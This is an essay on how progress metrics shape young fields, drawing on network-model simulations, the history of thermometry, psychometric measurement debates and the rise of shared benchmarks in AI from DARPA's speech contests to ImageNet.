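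Even a metric that measures exactly what people care about can do harm if it leads them all to drop an alternative at once. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) showed how this can happen, using a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

In his worked example, four medical researchers must choose between an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one that might be better or worse. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and each works on the treatment they think is better, so two of them test the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but by bad luck both experiments slightly favour the old one. Each result has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so by Bayes' rule each multiplies the odds in favour of the new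 treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

When all four hear about both results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are below one half, so everyone goes back to the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new treatment from further work on the old one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56, and she would have carried on testing.

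Zollman then simulated communities with different patterns of communication, running each 10,000 times. In the "cycle", researchers sit in a ring and see only their two neighbours' results, while in the "complete" network they see everyone's. The cycle settled on the better treatment more often, but the complete network reached its conclusions much faster. He found the same trade-off when he tried every possible network of up to six people: sparser networks were slower but more reliable.

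A public leaderboard brings a field closer to the complete network in Zollman's model because everyone sees at once which approach is ahead. Some critics blame leaderboards for narrowing the range of methods in AI research. In the model, the group can fail because early results are noisy and everyone acts on them together, even though nobody cheats and the measure is valid.

Zollman believed his ranking of the networks would hold whatever numbers he put into the model. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested this with at least 10,000 simulations at each setting. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment had worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and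 disappeared at 52.5 per cent. The advantage also shrank as communities grew or collected more data per round. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the cycle always found the better treatment, and the complete network found it in 99.12 per cent of runs. However, the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

Restricting communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning there are few researchers, little data, and rival methods of nearly equal quality. Young fields often have few people and little data, so the model is more relevant to them than to most of science. Rosenstock and colleagues were more cautious, because the models are so simplified that nobody can say which real communities they describe. They also pointed out that hiding results is an odd remedy for a shortage of data. It would be better for some stubborn or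 exploratory researchers to keep testing both options, or to require more evidence before anyone drops one. Both remedies can work with a shared metric, provided that an approach doesn't lose funding as soon as it scores low.

In a later review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepted that the value of diversity depends critically on how difficult the problem is. In support of diversity, he cited experiments in which people searched for good solutions in networks, and the group sometimes performed better when its members' view was limited. He also noted that groups that preserve diversity take longer to agree and may split into hostile camps. A field also cannot count on individuals to explore enough on their own, because whoever tries the unpopular option bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit.

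A recent simulation more closely resembles a field with a progress metric. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations of scientists who collected data from an artificial world, fitted small neural networks to it as their theories, and copied parts of one another's theories. In some communities, the scientists strongly preferred to copy whichever theories appeared most successful, and in others they copied almost at random. The scientists could see only how well a theory fitted the data they had gathered, but Louis and Dubova could also measure how well it described the artificial world.

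A stronger preference for apparent success improved the worst theories in a community (a correlation of 0.36) and harmed the best ones (−0.57), with almost no effect on the average. It also made the predictions of scientists working on the same part of the world much more similar. Louis and Dubova then had a program tune the communities' habits to make their theories look as successful as possible. Compared with communities given random settings, the tuned communities ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success and the 32nd for actual success.

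Some of this comes from an unusually poor measure. The simulated scientists judged theories on the same data they had used to build them, so a theory could score well by fitting noise. AI researchers guard against this by testing on data that a model hasn't seen. But better judgement didn't remove the whole problem. Even in communities that were good at recognising accurate theories, a strong preference for success left the best theories with a median error of about 88, compared with 68 in communities without the preference. The scientists had converged on the best theories available, leaving too few of them looking for better ones.

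Louis and Dubova warn that their results may have little application to real science, where nobody knows the structure of the world in advance. Their scientists could also hold only one theory at a time, and everyone in a community followed the same copying strategy. They suggest that following success works well when avoiding bad solutions matters most, but poorly when finding an excellent one matters most. A field still looking for its first paradigm usually needs an excellent solution. The electricians of the 1740s gained far more from Franklin's theory than they would have from a modest improvement in the other theories.

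## How did earlier sciences arrive at their first reliable measures?

People measured heat and cold for more than two centuries before physicists agreed on what heat was. They had no settled theory for judging which measurements to trust, and many of their measurements were bad for a long time, but they eventually developed one of the most reliable measures in science. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang explains how in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

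Nobody can observe temperature directly, so early experimenters had to infer it from something visible, such as the height of a column of mercury. They needed a rule relating height to temperature, but to find that rule by experiment they would have had to know the temperature already. For example, someone who wants to test whether mercury expands evenly as it warms needs a thermometer, and nobody can trust a thermometer without knowing how the fluid inside it expands.

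The choice of fluid greatly affected a thermometer's readings. Suppose an instrument maker fills three thermometers with mercury, alcohol and water, marks each one 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, and divides the space between the marks into equal degrees. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Chang's book, when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26.

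### From sensation to fixed points

At the start, the only instrument available was the human body, and it is a poor one. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

The thermoscope, a device in which a fluid rises or falls with heat, was an improvement even though it had no numerical scale and could show only which of two things was hotter. People trusted it because it mostly matched what they felt: the fluid rose near a fire and fell in snow. They could then use it to correct what their hands felt in the lukewarm water. Chang's account allows an instrument to correct the sense it was first checked against, because a new standard has to agree only sufficiently with the old one and can still contradict it in particular cases.

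A thermoscope can also help find fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. If the fluid stands at the same height in melting ice every time, melting ice is a candidate. A maker can then turn the thermoscope into a thermometer with numbers by marking two fixed points and dividing the distance between them. The NYU notes list 22 proposals for fixed points from about 1600 to 1771, including melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water a person could bear to keep a hand in. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standards, without reference to anyone else's.

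The boiling point of water was an unreliable fixed point for early thermometers. When the Royal Society of London set up a committee on the problem in 1776, the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on where water boiled, as Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Differences in air pressure explained part of this, so the committee specified a standard pressure. But the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc had found that dissolved air also mattered. After he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, the water reached 112.2 °C before it boiled. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac later found that ordinary water boiled at 101.2 °C in a glass vessel and 100.0 °C in a metal one.

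The chemist Henry Cavendish recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead of the water, which worked much better. In 1842 François Marcet found that when water boiled at more than 105 °C, the steam above it was only a few tenths of a degree over 100. Around 1880, however, John Aitken showed that steam could also cool below its usual temperature without condensing if the air contained no dust. The steam point had seemed fixed because ordinary air is nearly always dusty enough. Physicists had therefore used it as a standard for about a century without knowing that it depended on dust.

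### Regnault's modest test

Thermometers set to the same fixed points, the freezing and boiling points of water, still disagreed at temperatures in between if they used different fluids. De Luc tried to find the best fluid by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which should come to a temperature exactly halfway between the two, or 40 on his 80-degree scale. His mercury thermometer read 38.6 in the mixture, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2. He concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

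De Luc's calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree, whatever its starting temperature. To check this, he would have needed a thermometer he could trust. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the true temperature of mixtures of hot and cold water was higher than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's implied that it was lower.

Pierre-Simon Laplace attempted a proof from theory in 1821. Like many physicists at the time, he believed that heat was a fluid called caloric. He argued that the pressure P and temperature T of a gas depend on its density ρ and on the free caloric c in each molecule:

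$$P = K_1\rho^2c^2, \qquad T = K_2\rho c^2.$$

Dividing one by the other gives P = KρT, where K is a constant. Because density falls as volume rises, the volume of a gas at constant pressure must be proportional to its temperature, so a gas thermometer gives the true temperature. The algebra is correct and the conclusion is nearly correct, but caloric doesn't exist. An argument like this could persuade only people who already accepted the caloric theory.

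In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault avoided theories of heat as far as he could. He reasoned that thermometers of a trustworthy type must at least agree with each other under the same conditions. He called this property comparability and tested it by varying details of construction that should not affect the reading.

Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a crystal mercury thermometer read 360.5 and an ordinary glass one read 354.0. Regnault then compared two air thermometers filled to quite different pressures and found that they never differed by more than about 0.3 degrees up to 340 °C. But not all gases were interchangeable. At about 320 °C, a thermometer containing a different gas read almost 3 degrees below the air thermometer. Regnault decided to use only air for high temperatures.

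A type of thermometer can pass this test and still be wrong, because all thermometers of that type might share an error. Two types could also both pass and yet disagree, and then the test wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his apparatus, to measure the air temperature in some thin connecting tubes. This was reasonable because the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly affected the result. His test let him reject bad instruments without first knowing the true temperature, and most of the competing types failed it.

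### Kelvin's absolute scale

Regnault's standard still depended on the behaviour of a particular gas. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition of temperature that did not depend on any substance, and he found one in Sadi Carnot's theory of engines. Carnot had imagined a perfect engine that does work as heat flows through it from a hot body to a cold one. The engine's efficiency depends only on the two temperatures, whatever the engine is made of.

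In 1848 Thomson proposed that one degree should be the drop in temperature over which a unit of heat in such an engine always does the same amount of work. This made an awkward scale. A reading of 200 on the air thermometer became about 180. Carnot's theory also treated heat as something that passes through an engine undiminished, like water through a mill, and James Joule's experiments persuaded Thomson that some of it is converted into work. In 1854 he put forward a new definition:

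$$\frac{T_1}{T_2} = \frac{Q_1}{Q_2},$$

where Q₁ is the heat that a perfect engine takes in at temperature T₁, and Q₂ is the heat it gives out at T₂. If it takes in 400 units and gives out 300, the absolute temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3.

No one can build a perfect engine, so Thomson and Joule needed another way to connect the definition with real thermometers. An ideal gas would follow the new scale exactly. When an ideal gas flows through a narrow opening under the right conditions, its temperature stays the same, whereas most real gases cool slightly. Joule and Thomson measured the cooling and used it to calculate how far an air thermometer departs from the absolute scale. The answer was about 0.2 degrees at 200 °C and 0.4 at 300 °C. Regnault had chosen well. (Thomson had also chosen his second definition partly because it stayed close to the air thermometer, so some of the agreement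 was deliberate.)

The correction itself involved temperature, which seems to bring the circle back. Later physicists, including Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier, wrote the law for a real gas as pv = (1 − φ)RT, where p is its pressure, v its volume, R a constant and φ a small correction:

$$\varphi = 0.001173\,\frac{p}{p_0}\left(\frac{T_0}{T}\right)^3.$$

Here p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice. To calculate φ, a physicist needs T, the quantity they are trying to find. But φ is only about 0.1% near the freezing point, so an error of a whole degree in T changes the corrected temperature by less than a hundredth of a degree. The physicist can therefore calculate φ from the uncorrected reading, use it to correct the thermometer, and repeat with the better value.

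### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this way of making progress epistemic iteration, which he defines as creating "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one", to better achieve certain aims of inquiry. Researchers have to begin somewhere, so they start with a system they know may be faulty and use its results to improve it. The NYU notes distinguish two kinds of improvement. Enrichment adds something to the earlier system, as when a scale adds numbers to a thermoscope's ranking. Self-correction changes the system, as when thermoscopes led people to distrust their hands as a guide to temperature. Chang's own example of self-correction is looking through his glasses to see the scratches on them.

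The comparison with mathematics only partly holds. Newton's method for solving an equation also starts with a guess and uses it to calculate a better one. With a bad first guess, it may never settle on an answer, and a young field could have the same problem. But an equation has a solution before anyone looks for it, whereas Chang argues that an abstract concept such as absolute temperature has no values until someone has successfully connected it with physical operations. He therefore judges progress by qualities such as accuracy, consistency and scope rather than by closeness to the truth.

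*On inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, an essay by someone at the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives a more realist account. When instruments of very different designs agree, this is evidence that they are responding to a single cause, which deserves a name. The evidence is stronger when the designs differ more and the range of conditions is wider, but it isn't conclusive, because the instruments could be recording separate properties that happen to rise and fall together under the conditions tested. This account is more useful to a young field because it allows for failure. If several sensible measures keep disagreeing, there may be no single thing to measure. The essay raises this possibility for the capability of AI systems. One model may be better at programming and another at translating Latin, so which is more capable depends on which tasks people care about.

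### Kuhn on what numbers can do

In "The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science" (1961), Kuhn argued that useful measurement usually comes late. The road from scientific law to measurement, he wrote, "can rarely be traveled in the reverse direction". To find a regularity in numbers, scientists normally have to know which regularity they are looking for and design their instruments to detect it. *Quotation of the Day* (2013), a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, quotes the passage and adds that social scientists have even less chance of getting from measurement to law, because they study more complex things.

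*The Pendulum as a Social Institution* (Bloor, 2016) discusses one of Kuhn's examples, from chemistry. Before Dalton published his atomic theory, chemists' data on the weights in which substances combine were complicated and inconsistent. The theory implied that the weights should follow simple patterns, so chemists could adjust their instruments and techniques to look for those patterns, and their results improved. Kuhn compared this to a self-fulfilling prophecy.

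Kuhn also thought that textbooks give a false impression of measurement by printing predicted and observed numbers side by side, as if the match proved the theory. His joking "fifth law of thermodynamics" was that no experiment gives quite the expected result, so scientists have to decide how large a gap they will accept. As Bokulich and Bocchi explain in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, he noted that people who study spectra expected agreement to six or eight digits, while people working on the theory of stellar brightness were often satisfied with agreement within a factor of ten. He thought most measurement was "mopping up" after a theory had succeeded.

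Kuhn thought numbers played an important part in discovery. Most discrepancies between theory and measurement disappear when scientists improve their instruments or calculations. One that remains is hard to ignore and can help them see where to look for something new. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, and astronomers who took the discrepancy seriously found Neptune. Numbers can also help scientists choose between two existing theories. Both uses require a theory precise enough for scientists to measure how far off its predictions are.

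Some of the history of thermometry supports Kuhn. Experimenters did extensive qualitative work on boiling before they had a dependable fixed point, and Thomson couldn't have defined his scale without Carnot's theory. But Regnault's work counts against any strong version of Kuhn's thesis. He established the best thermometer of his time while deliberately avoiding theories of heat, and the main theories then available were wrong anyway. Measurement also led to laws, which Kuhn thought rare. In 1802 Gay-Lussac and Dalton each found that all gases expand by the same fraction when warmed by the same amount, using thermometers whose scales nobody had yet justified. Laws like this later became part of the theory that justified the scales.

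Kuhn wrote "rarely", so one case doesn't refute him. The philosopher Mariam Thalos separates whether a quantity can be measured on a given scale from how far to trust a particular reading. She argues that the first question comes before theory in an important sense, though not necessarily earlier in time. Something similar seems right for temperature. Regnault didn't need to know what heat was, but he needed stable phenomena and several instruments to compare, which earlier experimenters had spent two centuries providing.

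### Scores before theory in psychology

Intelligence tests, by contrast, came into wide use before psychologists agreed on what intelligence was. In 1905 Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon produced a test to identify French schoolchildren who needed extra help. Little more than a decade later, the United States Army gave intelligence tests to about 1.7 million men. Psychologists still disagreed even about whether intelligence was one ability or several, and in 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring suggested defining it as whatever the tests test.

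Test scores may only rank pupils, without measuring how much they differ in ability. Suppose two pupils in one class score 1 and 9, and two in another score 4 and 5. The first class has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. If the scores show only order, we could replace 1, 4, 5 and 9 with 1, 6, 7 and 9, which keeps the pupils in the same order. The averages then become 5 and 6.5, and the second class is ahead. Comparing averages like these is meaningful only if equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability.

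The Australian psychologist Joel Michell thinks that psychologists never properly checked whether the attributes they measure are quantitative. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), he divided measurement into a scientific task, showing that an attribute is quantitative, and an instrumental task, finding ways to estimate how much of it there is. He argued that psychologists had concentrated on the instrumental task and had adopted a definition of measurement that hid the scientific one. The definition came from S. S. Stevens, who in 1946 described measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to a rule. Shalizi, in a review of Michell's book *Measurement in Psychology*, points out that this definition would make social security numbers measurements of people.

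Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, went further and called psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, pathological. He meant that its practitioners had accepted a hypothesis without seriously testing it and had then ignored this omission.

Michell didn't think that the hypothesis was untestable. He recommended a method called conjoint measurement, which needs only rankings. Suppose that how well someone does on a puzzle depends on the person's ability added to the puzzle's easiness. If Ann does at least as well on puzzle 2 as Ben does on puzzle 1, and Ben does at least as well on puzzle 3 as Carl does on puzzle 2, then Ann must do at least as well on puzzle 3 as Carl does on puzzle 1. In symbols, with a for ability and x for easiness,

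$$a_A + x_2 \ge a_B + x_1 \quad\text{and}\quad a_B + x_3 \ge a_C + x_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a_A + x_3 \ge a_C + x_1.$$

This follows from adding the first two inequalities and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides. If people's results keep breaking the pattern, ability and easiness don't combine by addition.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, replied that Michell's criticism applied to the older theory of tests but was largely irrelevant to item response models. These models treat each answer as partly a matter of chance. In the simplest of them, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

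$$P = \frac{e^{\theta-b}}{1+e^{\theta-b}}.$$

The probability of a correct answer is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty, and about 73 per cent when ability is one unit higher. Researchers can compare such predictions with people's answers and find out if the model is wrong. Borsboom and Mellenbergh did not consider this approach pathological.

Michell (2004) answered that any claim to have measured something with these models depends on their weakest part, the assumption that errors follow a particular distribution. Without chance, people would get every question below their ability right and every question above it wrong, and their answers would show only the order of people and questions. The distances on the scale come from the assumed distribution of errors. One could stretch the ability scale, change the curve relating ability to the chance of a correct answer to match, and predict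 exactly the same answers.

Michell seems to be right that a well-fitting model doesn't show that ability is a quantity. This matters less to people who only need a ranking. A school that wants to find the pupils who need most help can rank them with a test, as early experimenters ranked temperatures with a thermoscope. Problems arise when people treat differences between test scores, or averages of them, as if they came from a thermometer.

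Some researchers hope that psychologists will eventually make the same progress as the makers of thermometers. Larroulet Philippi's *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* examines the strongest objection, that the problem lies in the attributes rather than the instruments. If happiness or depression isn't a quantity, better surveys can't make it one. Psychologists also have no obvious equivalent of melting ice. They can check whether two versions of a test agree, but Regnault's experience suggests that such agreement is only a minimum requirement.

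### Measuring nature and ranking researchers

Researchers can be rewarded for a higher score on a progress metric, unlike a higher reading on a thermometer. A physicist who recorded a higher temperature hadn't done better physics, so nobody had a reason to look for conditions that made thermometers read high. When De Luc heated water to 112.2 °C before it boiled, he had found a fault in using the boiling point as a standard, and others tried to correct it. If raising the boiling point had earned physicists jobs and funding, they would have had good reason to spend their time looking for ways to raise it further.

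Regnault's test would also be less reassuring for a metric. Choosing air as a standard doesn't change how it expands, but two benchmarks that rank today's methods the same way could give very different rankings after researchers spend a year improving their scores on one of them.

Bloor's essay compares a metal disc, which becomes a coin because people treat it as one, with a swinging stone, which goes on swinging whatever people call it. Perplexity is partly like each. How well a model predicts a text is a fact about the model, but a lower perplexity counts as progress only because researchers have agreed that it does, and they choose their projects accordingly. Heat, by contrast, stayed the same while people learned to measure it, which is partly why thermometer makers could take two centuries to correct their mistakes.

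## What did shared benchmarks do for artificial intelligence?

For its first thirty years, artificial intelligence had no agreed measure of progress. In the late 1980s some researchers began to compete on shared benchmarks, and by the 2010s most of the field judged new methods by their scores. Few young fields have adopted progress metrics so completely, so the history of AI is a good test of both Marks's hopes for such metrics and Ngo's fears about them.

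### Demonstrations that misled funders

The researchers who founded the field at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956 never agreed on what intelligence was. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Bernard Koch and David Peterson, 2024) describes how the founders soon split into camps. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to imitate the way people solve problems, John McCarthy wanted machines to reason by formal logic, and Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together. Computers were too weak to test these ideas on realistic problems, so each camp demonstrated its programs on toy problems, such as puzzles and worlds of virtual blocks, and assumed that success would carry over to harder tasks.

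The Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, gave the leading laboratories two or three million dollars a year with few conditions. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the grantees, fondly remembered 20 or 30 researchers meeting for a few days to help the agency plan its projects for the next year or two. In the 1980s some of its programme managers couldn't assess the work themselves, so they went by how nervous a speaker seemed and how the other grantees reacted. This is an extreme version of the deference to thought leaders that Marks complains about in alignment research.

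Machine translation was one of the first areas to lose its funders' confidence. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee, ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, to advise the government agencies funding it. In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC reported that the agencies had spent about $20 million in ten years and that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The report included four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One listed "onion/bow" among the plants in an experiment, because the system couldn't determine which meaning of a Russian word was intended. A 1954 demonstration had produced much more readable sentences, such as "Gasoline is prepared by chemical methods from crude oil", but it had used simple or selected text, and ALPAC called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

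ALPAC had some measurements of machine translation's usefulness and cost. People who read raw machine translations of physics papers worked 21 per cent more slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for machine translations that people had corrected, while human translators on contract cost $33. But the government had no reliable way to measure a translation's quality, and ALPAC wanted researchers to develop one. It also recommended that the government support linguistics as a science, whether or not the work seemed likely to improve translation.

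Pierce was harsher about speech recognition. In a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* in 1969, he compared its appeal to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". He complained that a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody gained any "simple, clear, sure knowledge" from it. Some work on machine translation continued, as the translation company Pangeanic notes, and DARPA paid for one more speech programme in the early 1970s. Otherwise, American funding for both subjects largely stopped until the mid-1980s.

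### The common task framework

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed funding speech recognition through a competition. His colleague Charles Wayne organised the first one in 1987. Their system became known as the common task framework, and it had four main parts.

The first was public training data. Every team received the same recordings with correct transcripts, so no team could win just by having better private data, and a newcomer could start without collecting any. Teams then had to transcribe test recordings they hadn't seen, which prevented them from winning by memorisation or by choosing examples that made their system look good, as the translators had done in 1954.

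The third part was a score that everyone accepted in advance. A common one for speech is the word error rate,

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where S is the number of words the system replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words actually spoken. If someone says "the ship did not leave the port" and the system writes "the ship did leave the sport", it has left out one word and replaced another, so its error rate is 2/7, or about 29 per cent. The example also shows how crude the score is. Leaving out "not" reverses the meaning of the sentence, but it costs no more than the slip over "port".

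Both companies and universities could enter the competition, and a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran the evaluations. Competitors had to explain their methods afterwards, so the others could copy the winner's methods.

According to Koch and Peterson, the first contest was between a Carnegie Mellon University system that used hand-written rules and a system from the company BBN that used a hidden Markov model. Such a model treats speech as a series of hidden states that produce sounds with certain probabilities, which are estimated from recordings. The method dated from the 1960s, and linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering". Years of argument had not settled the dispute, but a crude score did. The method won narrowly, to everyone's surprise, and won decisively the following year, when five more teams joined.

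Funders liked the framework because they could compare what different teams had achieved with their money, plot improvement from year to year, and stop worrying about being fooled by a good demonstration. Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Laboratories, told a 2011 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) that the framework began as insurance against fraud. He thought it had become an extraordinarily effective way for researchers to share techniques, and that its most important effects might be easier entry to the field and faster communication.

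Many speech researchers disliked shared benchmarks at first, and one complained that it was like being in first grade again. But people who had objected to two official tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour, and some groups took part without any funding. The benchmarks gave researchers the frequent feedback, and newcomers the clear starting point, that Marks wants for alignment research. Sceptical engineers were right that a benchmark can't make an impossible task possible, such as turning water into gasoline, but speech recognition turned out to be possible.

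### Image recognition from 2010 to 2017

The ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in recognising what a photograph shows, is the best-known benchmark used as a progress metric. Its organisers collected images from the web, paid online workers to label them, and gave competitors about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories. A system could make five guesses for each test image, and its error rate was the share of images for which no guess matched the label.

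The lowest error rate in the contest was 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, reached 15.3 per cent, about 11 percentage points ahead of the next team. The lowest rate fell to 3.57 per cent by 2015 and 2.25 per cent in 2017, the contest's last year. A researcher who practised the task and then labelled 1,500 images by hand got about 5 per cent wrong.

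Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that researchers adopted several standard techniques for training neural networks because those techniques improved ImageNet scores. They also note an oddity in the five-guess rule. If the label is "miniature schnauzer", a system that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks. A system that guesses standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, Irish terrier, mailbox and street sign gets none, even if the photograph shows a dog in a street with a mailbox and a sign.

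ImageNet can no longer show much progress. Researchers moved to a stricter rule that allows only one guess, and by 2022 the best systems were right about 91 per cent of the time. About a fifth of the images have more than one plausible label, so some of the remaining errors are probably not mistakes. In *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems treat the ImageNet era as over. People have since proposed dynamic benchmarks, which add new examples that current models get wrong, so the test gets harder as the models improve. The same researchers proved that progress on these benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

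### Koch and Peterson's monoculture

Koch and Peterson call early AI a protoscience, a field divided into rival schools much as electrical research was before Franklin. They think benchmarks ended this division by replacing what they call organic evaluation with formal evaluation. In organic evaluation, scientists gradually decide what a result is worth by reviewing it, citing it and trying to use it, and they weigh many qualities, such as accuracy, simplicity and explanatory power. Formal evaluation gives a quick, clear verdict on one or two of these qualities, and AI researchers chose accuracy.

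The drawback, according to Koch and Peterson, was an epistemic monoculture. The metaphor comes from farming, where growing a single crop can be very productive but reduces variety. If researchers can publish in the best places only by beating the highest score, their safest project is to improve the leading method slightly. After 2012 that method was deep learning, and the most dependable way to improve it was to use a larger network and more data. Large companies could do this more easily than universities, and they gained much of the influence over the field's direction that DARPA had once had.

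Koch and Peterson based this history on archives and 45 interviews, some with the officials who introduced formal evaluation at DARPA. They also searched about 90,000 papers, published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues, for terms associated with five approaches to AI. The number of papers on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while the number on the other approaches stayed roughly level. Koch and Peterson count that level output as a decline because the field was growing so fast.

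The publication data are weaker evidence for the monoculture than the interviews are. They show that most new work went into deep learning, but not that researchers abandoned the alternatives, and they can't show why researchers chose it. Researchers might have moved to deep learning because reviewers demanded high scores, because graphics chips had made large networks practical to train, or because it was the better method. Koch and Peterson accept that hardware, data and corporate money all contributed.

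Shared benchmarks don't by themselves make a field converge on a single method. For about 25 years after the first DARPA contests, several families of methods flourished, such as decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks. None was far ahead on accuracy, and reviewers still gave credit for strengths other than accuracy. Many papers included a learning curve, a graph of how a method's accuracy rose with the number of training examples, so a method that learned from little data could stand out. Tables that report only accuracy have since largely replaced these graphs.

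*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes how the use of benchmarks and the rise of large neural networks reinforced each other. Large neural networks excelled at accuracy, which benchmarks rewarded. Nobody could easily explain how these networks worked, so reviewers had little except benchmark scores to judge them by.

### When funding came to depend on metrics

Researchers who lived through the change disagree about whether it was good. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 people who work on language technology, from early-career to emeritus. The oldest remembered a small community where everybody knew each other and DARPA supplied "patient money" without asking for specific results. People judged a system by whether it did something no machine had done before.

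Benchmarks spread through language research in the 1990s and early 2000s. One interviewee gave much of the credit to Anthony Tether, who became director of DARPA in 2001. Before him, this person recalled, the agency funded wild ideas that might lead to a breakthrough, but under Tether its attitude was "show me the metrics". Some interviewees regretted that funders no longer supported ideas that did badly in early evaluations. Others thought comparing results had brought people together and helped the field drop methods that were elegant but didn't work.

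The field was also growing, from 715 people publishing at its main conferences in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022. Marks would expect benchmarks to attract newcomers, which may partly explain the growth. But some interviewees thought the growth had created the need for benchmarks, because the community had become too large for people to coordinate through personal acquaintance.

Most interviewees still considered benchmarks necessary, but nearly all found them increasingly insufficient. One said researchers typically wrote papers to get "another 2%" and the bold type that marks the best result in a table. Several thought this encouraged researchers to look for tricks that raise scores instead of studying how their models work. Interviewees also noticed that benchmarks stopped being useful sooner. Researchers had spent about 20 years improving their scores at labelling parts of speech, but they could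 exhaust a newer benchmark within a few years or even months.

These are the recollections of 26 people, some of whom joined the study on the recommendation of others, so they are better evidence of what researchers believe than of what metrics caused. Still, it is significant that people with such different opinions of benchmarks agree that researchers once needed the trust of a small group and later needed a benchmark score instead.

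### Did benchmarks help or hinder unpopular ideas?

The rise of deep learning seems to be a strong counterexample to Ngo's fear that a metric will make unorthodox work look like failure. By the early 2000s neural networks were out of fashion because they were slow and difficult to train and lacked the mathematical guarantees that reviewers admired in rival methods. AlexNet's design was nearly identical to that of a network from 1989, but AlexNet was much larger and was trained on graphics chips. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, said that without benchmarks such as ImageNet the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, if it ever did. He remembered "a lot of stigma" around the method, and thought that only striking results on a test that everyone understood could have changed people's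 minds.

However, some of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed blamed benchmarks for the long neglect of neural networks. Until about 2011, neural networks did poorly in evaluations, so funders had little reason to support them. If both accounts are right, benchmarks first discouraged the approach that later won, much as the robots in Lehman and Stanley's maze lost credit for moving away from the goal. The approach survived because a core group of researchers kept working on it despite their scores. If they had switched to methods that scored better, AlexNet might not have been built.

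Benchmarks therefore seem to have been most helpful to outsiders whose unpopular methods already worked on the accepted task. Researchers who disliked hidden Markov models or neural networks could still see that they had won. Benchmarks did little for anyone whose method needed another ten years, and less for anyone who thought the field was working on the wrong task. For example, a contest that supplied more than a million examples would have been no help to a researcher who wanted AI systems to learn from a handful, as children do.

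This partly supports Ngo's view that AI researchers gave up trying to understand cognition in order to improve more legible metrics. The common task framework did turn attention from theories of the mind to narrow tasks of military and commercial interest. But by the time DARPA introduced its contests, the theorists had already had three decades, generous funding and unusual freedom, and had found no way to settle their disagreements.

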